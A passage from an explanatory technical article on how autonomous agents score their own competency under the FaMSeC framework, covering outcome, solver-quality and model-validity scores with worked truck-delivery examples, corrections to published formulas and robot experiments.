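Israelsen and colleagues use the name "Omega ratio" for the zero-order version, in which $\alpha$ = 0. They say that it equals 1 for the example with results of +25 and −5, because the truck is equally likely to land on either side of $z^*$. In finance, the name refers to a different quantity. Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, defined Omega for an investment with returns between $a$ and $b$ as

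$$\Omega(r) = \frac{\int_r^b [1 - F(x)]\,dx}{\int_a^r F(x)\,dx}$$

where $r$ is the threshold that separates gains from losses, and $F(x)$ is the probability of a return no higher than $x$. Integrating by parts turns the top of this fraction into the UPM and the bottom into the LPM. Omega is therefore the first-order ratio, the one that Israelsen and colleagues use to calculate $I_O$. For results of +25 and −5 with a threshold of 0, it equals 5.

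Keating and Shadwick prove properties that confirm this. Their Omega equals 1 when the threshold is the average return. The zero-order ratio equals 1 at the median, where a gain and a loss are equally likely. They also calculate the zero-order ratio separately, as a "likelihood of gain to loss", for two investments that both average 7. With a threshold of 8, it is 0.338 for the more variable investment and 0.254 for the steadier one. Their formula for Omega gives about 0.18 and 0.12 for the same investments.

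The difference in naming doesn't affect any scores in the 2024 paper, but finance textbooks define the Omega ratio with the formula behind $I_O$, not the zero-order version.

Results about Omega therefore also apply to the expected outcome score. For example, Omega always falls as the threshold rises, so a stricter standard can never raise the truck's score. Rankings can also change with the threshold. *An Introduction to Omega* (Keating and Shadwick, 2002) compares two investments that both have an average return of 2 but have standard deviations of 3 and 6. The steadier investment has the higher Omega at any threshold below 2, and the more variable one does at any threshold above 2. Likewise, if two trucks have the same average outcome and the evaluator sets the threshold above it, the truck with more variable outcomes will score higher.

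The zero-order version is useful in its own right. With $k$ = 1, the score becomes the probability of success minus the probability of failure, which is easy to convert back into a success rate. The table below compares the two versions for the truck that earns 400 on a delivery and loses 1,300 on a capture, with $z^*$ = 0:

| Chance of a safe delivery | Zero-order score | First-order score |
|---|---|---|
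| 50% | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| 70% | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The zero-order score suits tasks that either succeed or fail, and tasks where the margin doesn't matter much. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed used it for agents that learn a model of their surroundings with deep neural networks, partly because observers can compare a predicted success rate directly with the observed one. The first-order score is better when some failures are much worse than others, such as a stolen cargo compared with a late delivery.

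### Scoring outcomes that are not rewards

A single total reward can be a poor measure of what the dispatcher cares about. The cautious truck that always arrives safely in twelve steps scores −1, the same as a truck that the gang always catches. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that, with these rewards, the score measures the truck's ability to reach the goal quickly, not its ability to avoid the gang.

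Generalized outcome assessment, which Conlon and colleagues developed, doesn't need rewards. The evaluator sorts every possible outcome into classes, so that each outcome belongs to exactly one class, and numbers the classes from worst to best. The agent simulates its policy as before and estimates the probability $P(z)$ that a run ends in class $z$. If $z^*$ is the lowest acceptable class, the ratio is

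$$\frac{\text{dUPM}}{\text{dLPM}} = \frac{\sum_{z \ge z^*} (z - z^* + 1)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z < z^*} (z^* - z)\,P(z)}$$

The "d" stands for discrete. The extra 1 in the numerator makes runs that end exactly in the lowest acceptable class count in the agent's favour. Without it, these runs would add nothing, and a truck that always did exactly what the dispatcher asked would get no credit. The agent can then convert the ratio to a score between −1 and +1 in the same way as before.

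For the truck, a dispatcher might use four classes: captured (0), late (1), on time (2) and early (3). The standard, or lowest acceptable class, is on time. Suppose the simulated truck is captured on 10% of runs, late on 20%, on time on 50% and early on 20%. The top of the fraction is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the bottom is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The ratio is 2.25 and the score is 0.38. The score is positive even though the average class, 1.8, is below the standard of 2. The extra 1 makes this possible, so the simple rule about the sign of the score no longer applies.

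The classes let an evaluator combine several concerns, such as lateness, damage and capture, in one ordering. But the numbering also sets how much each class matters. In the example, a capture counts as twice as bad as a late delivery, whether or not the dispatcher agrees.

Adding classes can also change the score even when the truck's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the dispatcher divides late deliveries into slightly late and very late, with 10% of runs in each. Captures are now three classes below the standard instead of two, and the score falls from 0.38 to 0.20. Two evaluators who agree on which outcomes are acceptable could therefore get different scores for the same truck.

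The agent could also calculate a separate score for each concern rather than use a single ordering. The dispatcher would then see one score for avoiding the gang and another for arriving on time. The cautious truck would do well on the first and badly on the second.

Both the reward version and the class version need only predicted outcomes, so they also work for agents that don't plan with an ordinary Markov decision process. Israelsen and colleagues note that the same calculation applies when the agent can't see the full state of the world, and that researchers have used generalized outcome assessment with robot motion planners. The calculation is much harder to apply to a model-free learning agent, which learns directly which actions lead to reward and has no model to simulate the task with.

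## How does an agent score its own planning algorithm?

A low expected outcome score can mean that the task is too hard or that the agent has planned badly. The solver quality factor, $I_S$, helps tell these apart. It takes the agent's model of the task as given and rates the policy that the agent's solver produced from it.

The agents that most need a solver quality score can't get one by comparing their solver's policy with the optimal policy, because they can't find the optimal policy in the time available. An agent that had the optimal policy would simply follow it and wouldn't need the score.

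In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues proposed a substitute, which the 2024 paper develops further. Their method compares the agent's solver with a better but slower one, using a separate model trained to predict how well the slower one would do. They wanted the score to reflect how well a solver handles the particular task, to allow comparisons between different kinds of solver, and to work for tasks that nobody has solved, such as a delivery on a new road network.

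### Comparing solvers by the rewards they earn

Solvers can produce different kinds of policy. Value iteration gives the truck an action for every joint position of truck and gang, while Monte Carlo tree search considers only the positions they could reach from their current ones.

The researchers considered comparing the values that two solvers assign to each state. In theory, a state's value under the best policy doesn't depend on the solver, so if the two values differ, at least one is wrong. But this comparison doesn't work when one of the solvers assigns no value to most states or represents the states differently.

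They also considered coverage, the proportion of all combinations of state and action that a policy deals with. Many good solvers skip most combinations on purpose, and high coverage does not guarantee a good plan. If an engineer stops value iteration after a few rounds, the truck has an action for every position but may still drive towards the gang. A well-tuned tree search covers far fewer positions and may plan much better.

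An agent can score its planning algorithm by comparing distributions of total reward. This works for any kind of solver because the agent can simulate the resulting policy and record its total reward. The expected outcome factor already uses simulated runs of the agent's own policy, so the agent can use the same runs for both scores.

The main drawback is computing time. Israelsen and colleagues say that simulating a policy usually takes less time than finding it. This is true of value iteration, which computes the whole policy once, but a tree search plans again at every step, so each simulated delivery contains many searches. If the search tries 1,000 imagined runs per decision, simulating 1,000 deliveries of ten steps each takes ten million imagined runs, unless the agent stores and reuses its earlier decisions.

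Comparing rewards also leaves out the solver's speed, even though the researchers list "does it take too long?" among the questions an evaluator might ask about a solver. A solver that takes an hour per decision gets the same score as one that takes a second if both choose the same moves.

### The trusted solver and the surrogate model

The candidate solver is the one the agent runs, and the trusted solver is the reference. The trusted solver can be any algorithm that uses more time, memory or processing power than the truck will have on the road, such as value iteration or a much deeper tree search. It doesn't have to be optimal. The researchers point out that many people can judge their own limits reasonably well without knowing the best way to do a task, as long as they have a high enough standard to compare themselves with.

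Because the truck can't run the trusted solver before every delivery, it uses a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict that solver's rewards from a description of the task. If it could run the solver every time, it would use the solver's policy.

The idea comes from empirical hardness models, which predict how long an algorithm will take to solve a particular problem. Theory describes how running time grows with problem size, but two problems of the same size can take very different times. Kevin Leyton-Brown, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham fitted statistical models to the running times of earlier problems to predict a new problem's running time from its measurable features. Their 2009 case study was on combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of goods and the auctioneer has to find the best set of bids to accept. Israelsen and colleagues used the same approach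 to predict total reward instead of running time.

Engineers train the surrogate before anyone deploys the truck:

1. They choose a trusted solver and a varied set of training tasks. They describe each task by features such as the number of junctions and the probability that the truck goes where it meant to.
2. The trusted solver finds a policy for each task.
3. A computer simulates each policy many times and records the total rewards.
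4. A learning algorithm adjusts the surrogate until its predictions stop getting closer to those rewards.

When the truck receives a new task, it uses the surrogate to score itself:

1. The candidate solver finds a policy for the task.
2. The truck simulates that policy and records the total rewards.
3. The surrogate predicts the rewards that the trusted solver would have earned.
4. The truck compares the two distributions and converts the difference into a score.

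The surrogate can be almost any model that makes numerical predictions. For the truck, the researchers used two neural networks, one to predict the average reward and one to predict the spread of rewards. They trained both networks on 341 randomly generated road-network problems, with a tree search as the trusted solver. Each network in the 2018 version had three hidden layers, which the researchers described as probably more than such a simple problem needed. They wanted to show that a complex model whose workings nobody can inspect would also work.

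### From two distributions to one score

The score depends on how much the two reward distributions overlap, which one has the higher average, and whether the gap between the averages is large for this kind of task.

The Hellinger distance measures the overlap. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ of total reward $r$, it is

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \sqrt{P(r)\,Q(r)}\;dr}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The researchers describe each distribution only by its mean, $\mu$, and standard deviation, $\sigma$, and treat it as a normal (bell-shaped) curve. With $T$ for the trusted solver and $C$ for the candidate, the distance then has a simple formula:

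$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_T\sigma_C}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_C)^2}{4(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2)}\right)$$

A distance alone would be the same for a much better candidate as for a much worse one, so the score also includes the sign of the difference between the means.

The distance can also exaggerate a trivial difference. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of two solvers with mean rewards of 1 and 2 and almost no spread. The distributions barely overlap, so the distance is practically 1. But if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000, a difference of one point hardly matters. They correct for this by dividing the gap by $r_H - r_L$, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards that they expect from the trusted solver over many tasks:

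$$f = \frac{|\mu_C - \mu_T|}{r_H - r_L} \qquad\quad q = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\,\sqrt{f}\;H$$

They tried using $f$ itself instead of its square root but didn't get sensible results. The square root gives small gaps more weight, so a gap of 1% of the range multiplies the distance by 0.1 instead of 0.01. They chose the square root because the scores "make sense", and suggested that user studies could find a better power.

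The last step converts $q$ into a score between 0 and 2:

$$I_S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5q}}$$

A score of 1 means the candidate is as good as the trusted solver, a score near 0 means it is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better. In the example with means of 1 and 2, the better solver scores 1.06 against the other.

The expected outcome factor uses a different scale, where +1 is the best possible score. If the gang will catch the truck on a network whatever the truck does, both solvers fail equally. If the surrogate predicts this correctly, the truck scores −1 for expected outcome and 1 for solver quality.

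Suppose the trusted solver averages 500 with a standard deviation of 400, the candidate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 800, and the range $r_H - r_L$ is 2,000.

1. The gap between the means is 500, so $f$ = 0.25 and its square root is 0.5.
2. The formula for normal curves gives $H^2$ = 0.173, so $H$ = 0.416.
3. The candidate has the lower mean, so $q$ = −0.5 × 0.416 = −0.208.
4. The score is 2 / (1 + $e^{1.04}$) = 0.52.

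The truck should therefore report that its planner is much weaker than the reference.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The formulas above correct errors in the published versions. The 2024 paper subtracts the candidate's mean from the trusted solver's mean, which gives worse solvers higher scores. This contradicts the paper's experiments, where weaker planners score below 1. The 2018 paper subtracts in the right order but takes the square root of the signed gap, which is not a real number when the candidate is worse. Its text treats $f$ as never negative, so the researchers must have intended to use the gap's absolute value.

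Both papers also divide $q$ by 5 in the last formula instead of multiplying it by 5, although they say that the score levels off at around $q$ = ±1. Division gives scores of 0.90 and 1.10 at those values, far from the ends of the scale. Almost every score would fall between them, because $H$ can't exceed 1 and $f$ exceeds 1 only if the gap between the solvers is wider than the whole range of rewards. Multiplication gives 0.01 and 1.99.

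The published test case supports multiplying by 5 rather than dividing by 5. It compares an invented candidate solver with an invented trusted solver. The candidate has a lower mean reward and more spread, and it scores 0.667 with a reward range of 5 and 0.002 with a range of 0.05. With division, a score of 0.667 would require a gap between the means of at least twelve times the range, even though a range of 5 is described as "large" for this case. With multiplication, a gap of about 2% of the range could be enough. The two scores also confirm the square root in the formula, since making the range 100 times smaller makes the exponent ten times larger. Multiplying by 5 is still an inference from the published scores, as neither paper gives the formula in that form.

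The 2024 paper's general formula for the Hellinger distance also leaves out the outer square root, so it gives the squared distance. The 2018 paper labels the squared form correctly and takes its square root before using it.

These differences have a large effect on the worked example:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Corrected version | 0.52 |
| Trusted mean minus candidate mean | 1.48 |
| Division by 5 | 0.98 |
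| Squared distance in place of the distance | 0.79 |
| Trusted mean minus candidate mean, and division by 5 | 1.02 |

With both the wrong sign and the division, a dispatcher would read that the truck's planner is slightly better than the reference.

### How far ahead should the truck look?

The researchers tested the score on two road networks, varying how many moves ahead the tree search looks. They simulated the trusted solver directly instead of using the surrogate, so the results show how the score behaves but not how accurate the surrogate's predictions are.

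The smaller network has 13 junctions. The search tried 100 imagined runs for each decision, and the trusted solver looked nine moves ahead.

| Search depth | Solver quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 9 (trusted) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.01 |

The trusted solver scores 1 against itself, as it should. Looking more than six moves ahead barely changes the score, so a truck with limited computing power could use a depth of 6 on this network without losing much.

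The larger network has 45 junctions, and the search tried 1,000 imagined runs for each decision. The trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead.

| Search depth | Solver quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 13 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.62 |
| 19 | 0.64 |
| 22 | 0.91 |
| 25 (trusted) | 1.00 |
| 28 | 1.08 |

Israelsen and colleagues emphasise that planners that do well on the small network fail on the large one. Planners with depths of 7 and 10 both scored about 1 on the 13-junction network but 0.37 and 0.43 on the 45-junction one, even with ten times as many imagined runs. This is useful to a dispatcher, who could not predict the failure from the same truck's deliveries on the small network.

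The score of 0.83 at depth 1 is odd because a truck that looks one move ahead shouldn't plan better than one that looks 19 ahead. The researchers suggest that the depth-1 truck acts with little foresight and keeps moving, while trucks with depths from 4 to 19 can detect the danger of capture, so they wait and collect a penalty at every step. At 200 per step, hiding for ten steps incurs the same penalty as a capture.

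This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a truck can score fairly high without being good at deliveries. A depth-1 truck that the gang catches quickly loses less reward than a truck that hides for a long time and then gets through, though the dispatcher would probably prefer the late delivery. The score can't correct for this because the problem lies in the reward function, which the score uses to measure both solvers.

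### Changing the task as well as the solver

The next tests used the surrogate on the 13-junction network and varied the probability that the truck moves as intended. The trusted solver looked eight moves ahead, and the candidates looked three moves and one move ahead. Each search now simulated 1,000 runs, and the penalty per step was 100.

| Candidate's search depth | Truck goes where it meant to 25% of the time | Truck goes where it meant to 75% of the time |
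|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better than the trusted solver | Slightly worse |
| 1 | Moderately worse | Much worse |

Both candidates do worse relative to the trusted solver when the truck is easier to control. Planning far ahead helps little if the truck usually ends up somewhere other than where it was steered. One score can't describe a solver in general, because the depth-3 planner is good enough for a truck that can barely steer but a little too weak for one that steers well.

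In a final test, the researchers also varied the exploration setting, which controls how readily the search tries unpromising actions. They compared the solvers at two combinations of settings, A and B. The depth-3 candidate was slightly worse than the trusted solver at both, while the depth-1 candidate was slightly better at A and moderately worse at B.

Even without a candidate to compare, the surrogate's predictions showed that the trusted solver does best when the truck almost always moves as intended and the search explores a lot. When the truck goes astray more than about 10% of the time, the rewards become much more variable. Above about 35%, changing the exploration setting may do little to help. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that an engineer whose truck has to work under those conditions should adjust other settings or try another kind of solver.

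All the candidates in these experiments were tree searches, as was the trusted solver. The researchers argued in 2018 that the score isn't limited to tree searches, since it uses only reward distributions, which any solver can supply. This follows from the formula, but the experiments don't show whether the scores are sensible when, for example, a neural network trained by trial and error is compared with a tree search.

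### How the choice of reference affects the score

How reassuring a score of 1 is depends on how good the trusted solver is. Israelsen and colleagues say that the trusted solver may be optimal or "abysmal", and that it will probably do very badly on some tasks of the same class. A candidate that does equally badly on those tasks would still score 1.

In the experiments, a planner with a depth of 28 scored 1.08 against the trusted depth of 25, and the depth-3 planner beat the depth-8 reference when the truck was hard to control. The road networks were small enough for value iteration to solve exactly, and the researchers name it as a possible trusted solver. With an optimal reference, scores clearly above 1 should be rare, and a score of 1 would mean that the truck's planner could hardly be improved. This option isn't available for larger problems, which is why the method uses a trusted solver.

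The score also depends on the range $r_H - r_L$. If the engineers add disastrous networks to the training set, the range widens and every score moves closer to 1. In the worked example, increasing the range from 2,000 to 8,000 raises the candidate's score from 0.52 to 0.75, although neither solver has changed. Scores from two trucks are therefore comparable only if both use the same trusted solver and the same training range.

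### What the mean and standard deviation leave out

The truck's total rewards usually form two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures, but a normal curve has only one peak. The researchers admit that their normal approximation can be "a stretch" for the truck, though they found that it often captures enough information.

The formula can miss a difference that a dispatcher would care about. Suppose the trusted solver earns 1,000 on half of its runs and loses 1,000 on the other half, while the candidate earns 500 on 80% of its runs and loses 2,000 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000, so the formula treats them as identical and the candidate scores 1. But the candidate's truck fails on a fifth of its trips instead of half, and loses twice as much when it fails.

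The 2024 paper suggests comparing histograms of the rewards if the normal curves are too crude. In this example the histograms wouldn't overlap at all, so $H$ would be 1. But the score would still be 1, because the formula multiplies $H$ by the gap between the means, which is zero.

Spread also has an unexpected effect when the means are slightly different. Suppose the trusted solver has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 400, and the range is again 2,000:

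| Candidate's mean | Candidate's standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 520 | 1,200 | 1.12 |
| 480 | 1,200 | 0.88 |
| 480 | 133 | 0.88 |

The sign of the score depends only on the means, while the Hellinger distance increases whenever the spreads differ, in either direction. The erratic planner with a mean of 520 therefore scores higher than the steadier one with the same mean, and the very steady and erratic planners with a mean of 480 get the same score. Extra variance further penalizes the depth-1 candidate, as the researchers say, only because its mean was already lower than the trusted solver's.

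### Tasks unlike the training set

The surrogate is trained on a limited set of tasks, and its predictions can be badly wrong for a task unlike any of them. If a truck's surrogate was trained only on small towns and the truck is given a job in a city, the surrogate will still produce a mean and a standard deviation, and the truck will have no way to tell that they are unreliable. Israelsen and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the surrogate should also predict its own uncertainty, to indicate where to trust it. Gaussian processes, one of the kinds of model they suggest, do this by default. However, the computing time of the simplest version grows with the cube of the number of training examples, while the time to train a neural network grows only in proportion to that number.

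The surrogate's accuracy also depends on its features. Two networks may have the same number of junctions and the same transition probability, but one may have several escape routes and the other a single road past the gang. If the features don't describe the layout, the surrogate predicts the same rewards for both. A candidate that plans perfectly on the harder network would then fall short of the prediction and get a low score, and the dispatcher would blame the planner for a shortfall caused by the road layout.

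## How could an agent test whether its model fits the world?

The model validity factor, $I_M$, is meant to catch errors in the agent's model, which the other two scores rely on without checking, but FaMSeC has no finished formula for it. Israelsen and colleagues describe the kind of calculation it needs without specifying the details, and other Boulder researchers have tested one candidate score on a small robot.

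Israelsen and colleagues treat model validity as goodness of fit. The agent keeps an execution log of each run, listing its states, actions and rewards. The test measures how probable these logs are if the model is right, and the competency standard is the worst fit the evaluator will accept. The policy that produced the logs doesn't have to be optimal, because the test evaluates the model's predictions rather than the choice of actions. If the logs use the same states, actions and rewards as the model, only the transition probabilities need testing.

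### A test on forty moves

Suppose again that the truck's model gives each move a 0.7 probability of ending at the intended junction. In an invented log of 40 moves, the truck reached the intended junction on 20.

The model predicts 28 successes and 12 failures. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed and predicted counts, each divided by the predicted count:

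$$\chi^2 = \frac{(20-28)^2}{28} + \frac{(20-12)^2}{12} \approx 7.6$$

The test has one degree of freedom, because the number of successes fixes the number of failures. If the model were right, a statistic at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.006 (the p-value). An evaluator who rejects models with p-values below 0.05 would reject this one.

Israelsen and colleagues ask for "the probability" that the agent's model generated the logs. A goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value, which is not that probability. Calculating the probability would also require rival models and a judgement of how plausible each was beforehand.

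The p-value depends on the number of moves as well as the size of the model's error, so it doesn't measure how wrong the model is. The same 50% success rate over only 10 moves gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is weak evidence against the model. With 2,720 successes in 4,000 moves, the statistic is again 7.6, but the success rate is 68%, so close to the model's 70% that the difference would hardly change the truck's best route. A sensible standard would therefore also set a tolerance, such as a success rate within five percentage points of the model's.

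The test can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the truck succeeds on all 20 of its moves on main roads but only 8 of 20 in narrow streets. The total is 28 out of 40, as predicted, so the statistic is zero. Testing the two kinds of road separately gives a combined statistic of 17.1 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.0002. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which conditions to separate, and each division leaves fewer moves in each group.

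### The surprise index

The probability of a log is hard to interpret on its own. A particular log with exactly the predicted 28 successes in 40 moves has a probability of about 2 in 100 billion, because there are so many possible logs. Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015) illustrate the problem with a fair coin in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*. Any particular sequence of 5 tosses has a probability of 1/32, while any particular sequence of 20 has a probability of about one in a million, although the model of the coin is equally correct in both cases.

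They use the surprise index, which J. Habbema proposed in 1976, to put an observation in context. It adds up the probabilities of all the possible observations that are less probable than the one that occurred:

$$SI(c) = \sum_{c_i:\,\Pr(c_i) < \Pr(c)} \Pr(c_i)$$

Here $c$ is the observation and the $c_i$ are all the observations the model allows. The index lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more surprise, despite the name. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) explains that Warren Weaver's measure of the same name uses a different formula, in which a higher value means more surprise.

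For the truck's 40 moves, the less probable logs are those with fewer than 20 successes. Their probabilities add up to 0.0024, so the observed log is very surprising. A low index can mean that the model is wrong or that something rare has happened.

Under this definition, every sequence of fair coin tosses has an index of 0, because no sequence is less probable than any other of the same length. An index of 0 also indicates the greatest possible surprise, so a perfect model of a fair coin would get the worst possible score. Zagorecki and colleagues present the result as an advantage, because the 5-toss and 20-toss models now have the same index. Counting equally probable observations in the sum would raise the index to 1 for both models.

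The index also misses some errors entirely. If the truck succeeds on all 40 moves, its log is the most probable one under the model, and the index is almost exactly 1. The chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.00003, because the model predicts that 30% of moves will fail and none did. Although the truck does better than predicted, the model is still wrong and could make the truck avoid good routes.

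#### Calculating the index

An exact calculation has to go through every possible observation. Forty moves with two possible results each allow about a trillion logs. The example has a shortcut because all logs with the same number of successes are equally likely, but most models have no such shortcut.

Zagorecki and colleagues worked with Bayesian networks, which represent the dependencies between many uncertain quantities as a graph. The probability of one complete set of values is a product of many smaller probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Sums of many terms often follow a normal curve approximately, which gives a quick method:

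1. Draw many random cases from the model.
2. Calculate the logarithm of each case's probability.
3. Find the mean, $\mu$, and standard deviation, $\sigma$, of these logarithms.
4. Take the proportion of a normal curve with this mean and standard deviation that lies below the logarithm of the observed case's probability.

This proportion approximates the index. For the truck's 40 moves, $\mu$ is −24.4, $\sigma$ is 2.46, and the logarithm for the observed log is −31.2. The approximation gives 0.0029, close to the exact 0.0024, but this is an easy case because the moves are independent and alike. The 2015 paper describes the method as reliable but reports no accuracy figures.

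The paper suggests a use for the index that would suit the truck. An agent with several models, each for a different situation, could calculate the index under each and choose the model that fits best. The paper says to choose the model with the lowest index, but by the paper's own definition, that model fits worst.

Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, found an exact formula for measurements that follow a joint normal distribution. The less probable measurements are then simply those further from the mean, if the distance takes the spread and correlations into account. With $N$ measurements of $p$ numbers each, the formula is

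$$SI = 1 - F_{\chi^2_{Np}}\!\left((y-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\right)$$

where $y$ contains all the measurements, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance that the model predicts, and $F$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $Np$ degrees of freedom. In this case the index equals the p-value of a chi-square test.

The formula was tested on simulated spacecraft that followed a reference orbit, with the real sensor's noise set above, at, or below the level the model assumed. The index fell to 0 when the sensor was noisier than assumed and rose to 1 when it was more precise. When the model was exactly right, the index averaged 0.5 over 100 simulations, because a correct model makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

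An index near 1 does not show that the model is right. If the index stays near 1 over many runs, the model predicts more variation than actually occurs. The raw index can't serve as a score on which a perfect model gets 1. An evaluator would do better to check whether its values over many runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Ratheesh and colleagues also applied the index to a learned policy that keeps a spacecraft near its orbit. They started the simulated spacecraft with one, three or five times the initial-state uncertainty used in training. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft stayed on course and dropped when it strayed, which happened earlier with more initial uncertainty. The drop is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. A spacecraft can leave its expected orbit because the model of its motion is wrong or because the policy steers badly, and the framework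 assigns these faults to different factors.

Scoring long runs also takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to invert the matrix $\Sigma$. Ratheesh and colleagues therefore used only 100 measurements per trajectory. Each measurement has six numbers, so $\Sigma$ has 600 rows and 600 columns.

### Watching the model during a run

The surprise index can also determine when an agent should reassess itself during a run. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used it in an algorithm that checks the model cheaply and often, and repeats the expensive outcome assessment only when the check fails:

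1. Before the run, the agent simulates the task and stores the predicted distribution of its state at each moment. It uses the same simulations for its first outcome assessment.
2. During the run, it regularly compares its observed state with the stored prediction for that moment.
3. It calculates a surprise index for each variable that its designers chose to monitor, such as its position along each axis, and takes the lowest as its model validity score.
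4. If the score falls below a threshold, $\delta$, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its present state, stores the new predictions and reports a new outcome assessment.

In symbols, the score at time $t$ is

$$I_M(t) = \min_i \, SI(s_{t,i},\, \pi_{t,i})$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the observed value of variable $i$ and $\pi_{t,i}$ is its predicted distribution. Conlon and colleagues call the score Model Quality Assessment and present it as a new FaMSeC metric.

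#### An early version with a changing map

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* describes an earlier version. A simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid while avoiding craters and patches of dust. It monitored how many of each it could see within 10 squares and reassessed its choice of goal whenever the index fell below 0.05. The researchers ran 100 deliveries for each method on a fixed map, and another 100 on a map where the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge.

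On the fixed map, reassessing during the run made no difference. On the changing map, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. Its confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles midway and rose when they removed them. The robot monitored what lay ahead, so it could change its goal before it reached a crater.

#### Tests on a wheeled robot

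In their 2024 experiments, Conlon and colleagues instead monitored the robot's position once a second. They ran 20 trials per condition in simulation and 20 with a real wheeled robot in a 4-by-10-metre laboratory area. The model either included everything on the route, left out a patch that slowed and jolted the robot, or left out an obstacle that blocked the path. In the laboratory, sandbags formed the rough patch and a cardboard box was the obstacle.

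| Condition | Average score in simulation | Average score in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Model includes the rough patch | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Model leaves out the rough patch | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Model leaves out the obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The first two conditions both included the rough patch and differed only in what the robot knew about it, so the drop in the score reflects the error in the model rather than the difficulty of the route. The drop was much smaller in the laboratory, so a threshold that works in simulation may need adjusting for a real robot.

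The scores of 0.88 and 0.91 are higher than a correct model would produce on average, because each index would average 0.5 and the lowest of several would average less. An index of 0.88 means the robot was only about 0.15 standard deviations from its predicted position, so the model probably predicted far more variation than there was. In tests of different thresholds, the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 m so that small deviations would not all count as surprising when the simulations agreed. With that minimum, a threshold of 0.05 triggers a reassessment only when the robot is about 2 m from its predicted position on one axis.

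A wide spread prevents false alarms, but it also hides small, persistent errors. If the model were exactly right, a single monitored variable would still fall below 0.05 on 5% of checks, or about three times in a 60-second run. Each of these false alarms could trigger an outcome assessment, which took about 46 seconds on average, while a check of the model took about 0.003 seconds.

Conlon and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0, which allows only the assessment before the run, to 1, which means constant reassessment. Higher thresholds kept the reported confidence closer to what constant reassessment would give (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but reassessment then took up more of the run (a correlation of 0.86). They concluded that a threshold close to zero was a good compromise for their robot. They suggest a higher one for a Mars rover, where early warning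 matters most, and a lower one for a food-delivery robot, where needless delays matter more.

In a final demonstration with a threshold of 0.05, a box appeared in front of the real robot, and the robot stopped. It fell further behind its predicted position until the algorithm triggered a new assessment, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The human supervisor then steered it around the box and handed back control, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The team ran the demonstration ten times, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, so it doesn't show how an ordinary operator would respond.

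The new assessment was useful because the robot's camera had recognised the box, which carried a printed marker, and added it to the model. Detecting a mismatch does not repair the model. If a truck keeps slipping on ice that its sensors can't detect, the algorithm will detect that the truck is late but simulate the rest of the trip on dry roads. The new report will therefore be too optimistic, even though it starts from the truck's actual position.

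### Models and routes that are hard to test

A truck on its first run on a road network has no logs for testing the transition probabilities its designers set by hand. A check during the run can catch a mistake within a few moves, but by then the dispatcher has already decided to send the truck.

Some models can't supply the probabilities that the test needs. A simulator used for tree search only has to produce a possible next state, so it may be unable to calculate the probability of an observed state. The agent can instead estimate a distribution by running the simulator many times, as Conlon's robot did with ten simulations and a normal curve for each variable. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. The method also becomes impractical when the state has many variables that depend on each other.

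Neural networks that learn to predict the next state raise similar difficulties. The state may be a camera image with thousands of values. If the agent checked 1,000 values separately, about 50 would fall below a threshold of 0.05 at every check even if the network were exactly right, so the lowest index would not show whether the network was wrong. Designers also have to set some logs aside for testing, because a network usually fits the logs it learned from better than new ones. Israelsen and colleagues describe goodness-of-fit tests for high-dimensional models of both kinds as an open challenge.

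Even with a simple model and plenty of logs, much of the model may go untested. The 45-junction network has 10,125 combinations of joint position and action, and 40 moves can cover at most 40 of them. The logs are also biased because the truck's policy avoids roads that the model rates as dangerous. If the model is too pessimistic about a road, the truck may never take it and so never record the evidence that would correct the mistake. A good fit on familiar roads is therefore weak evidence about an unfamiliar detour, and a score should include the conditions that the logs covered.

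### Checks that don't need logs

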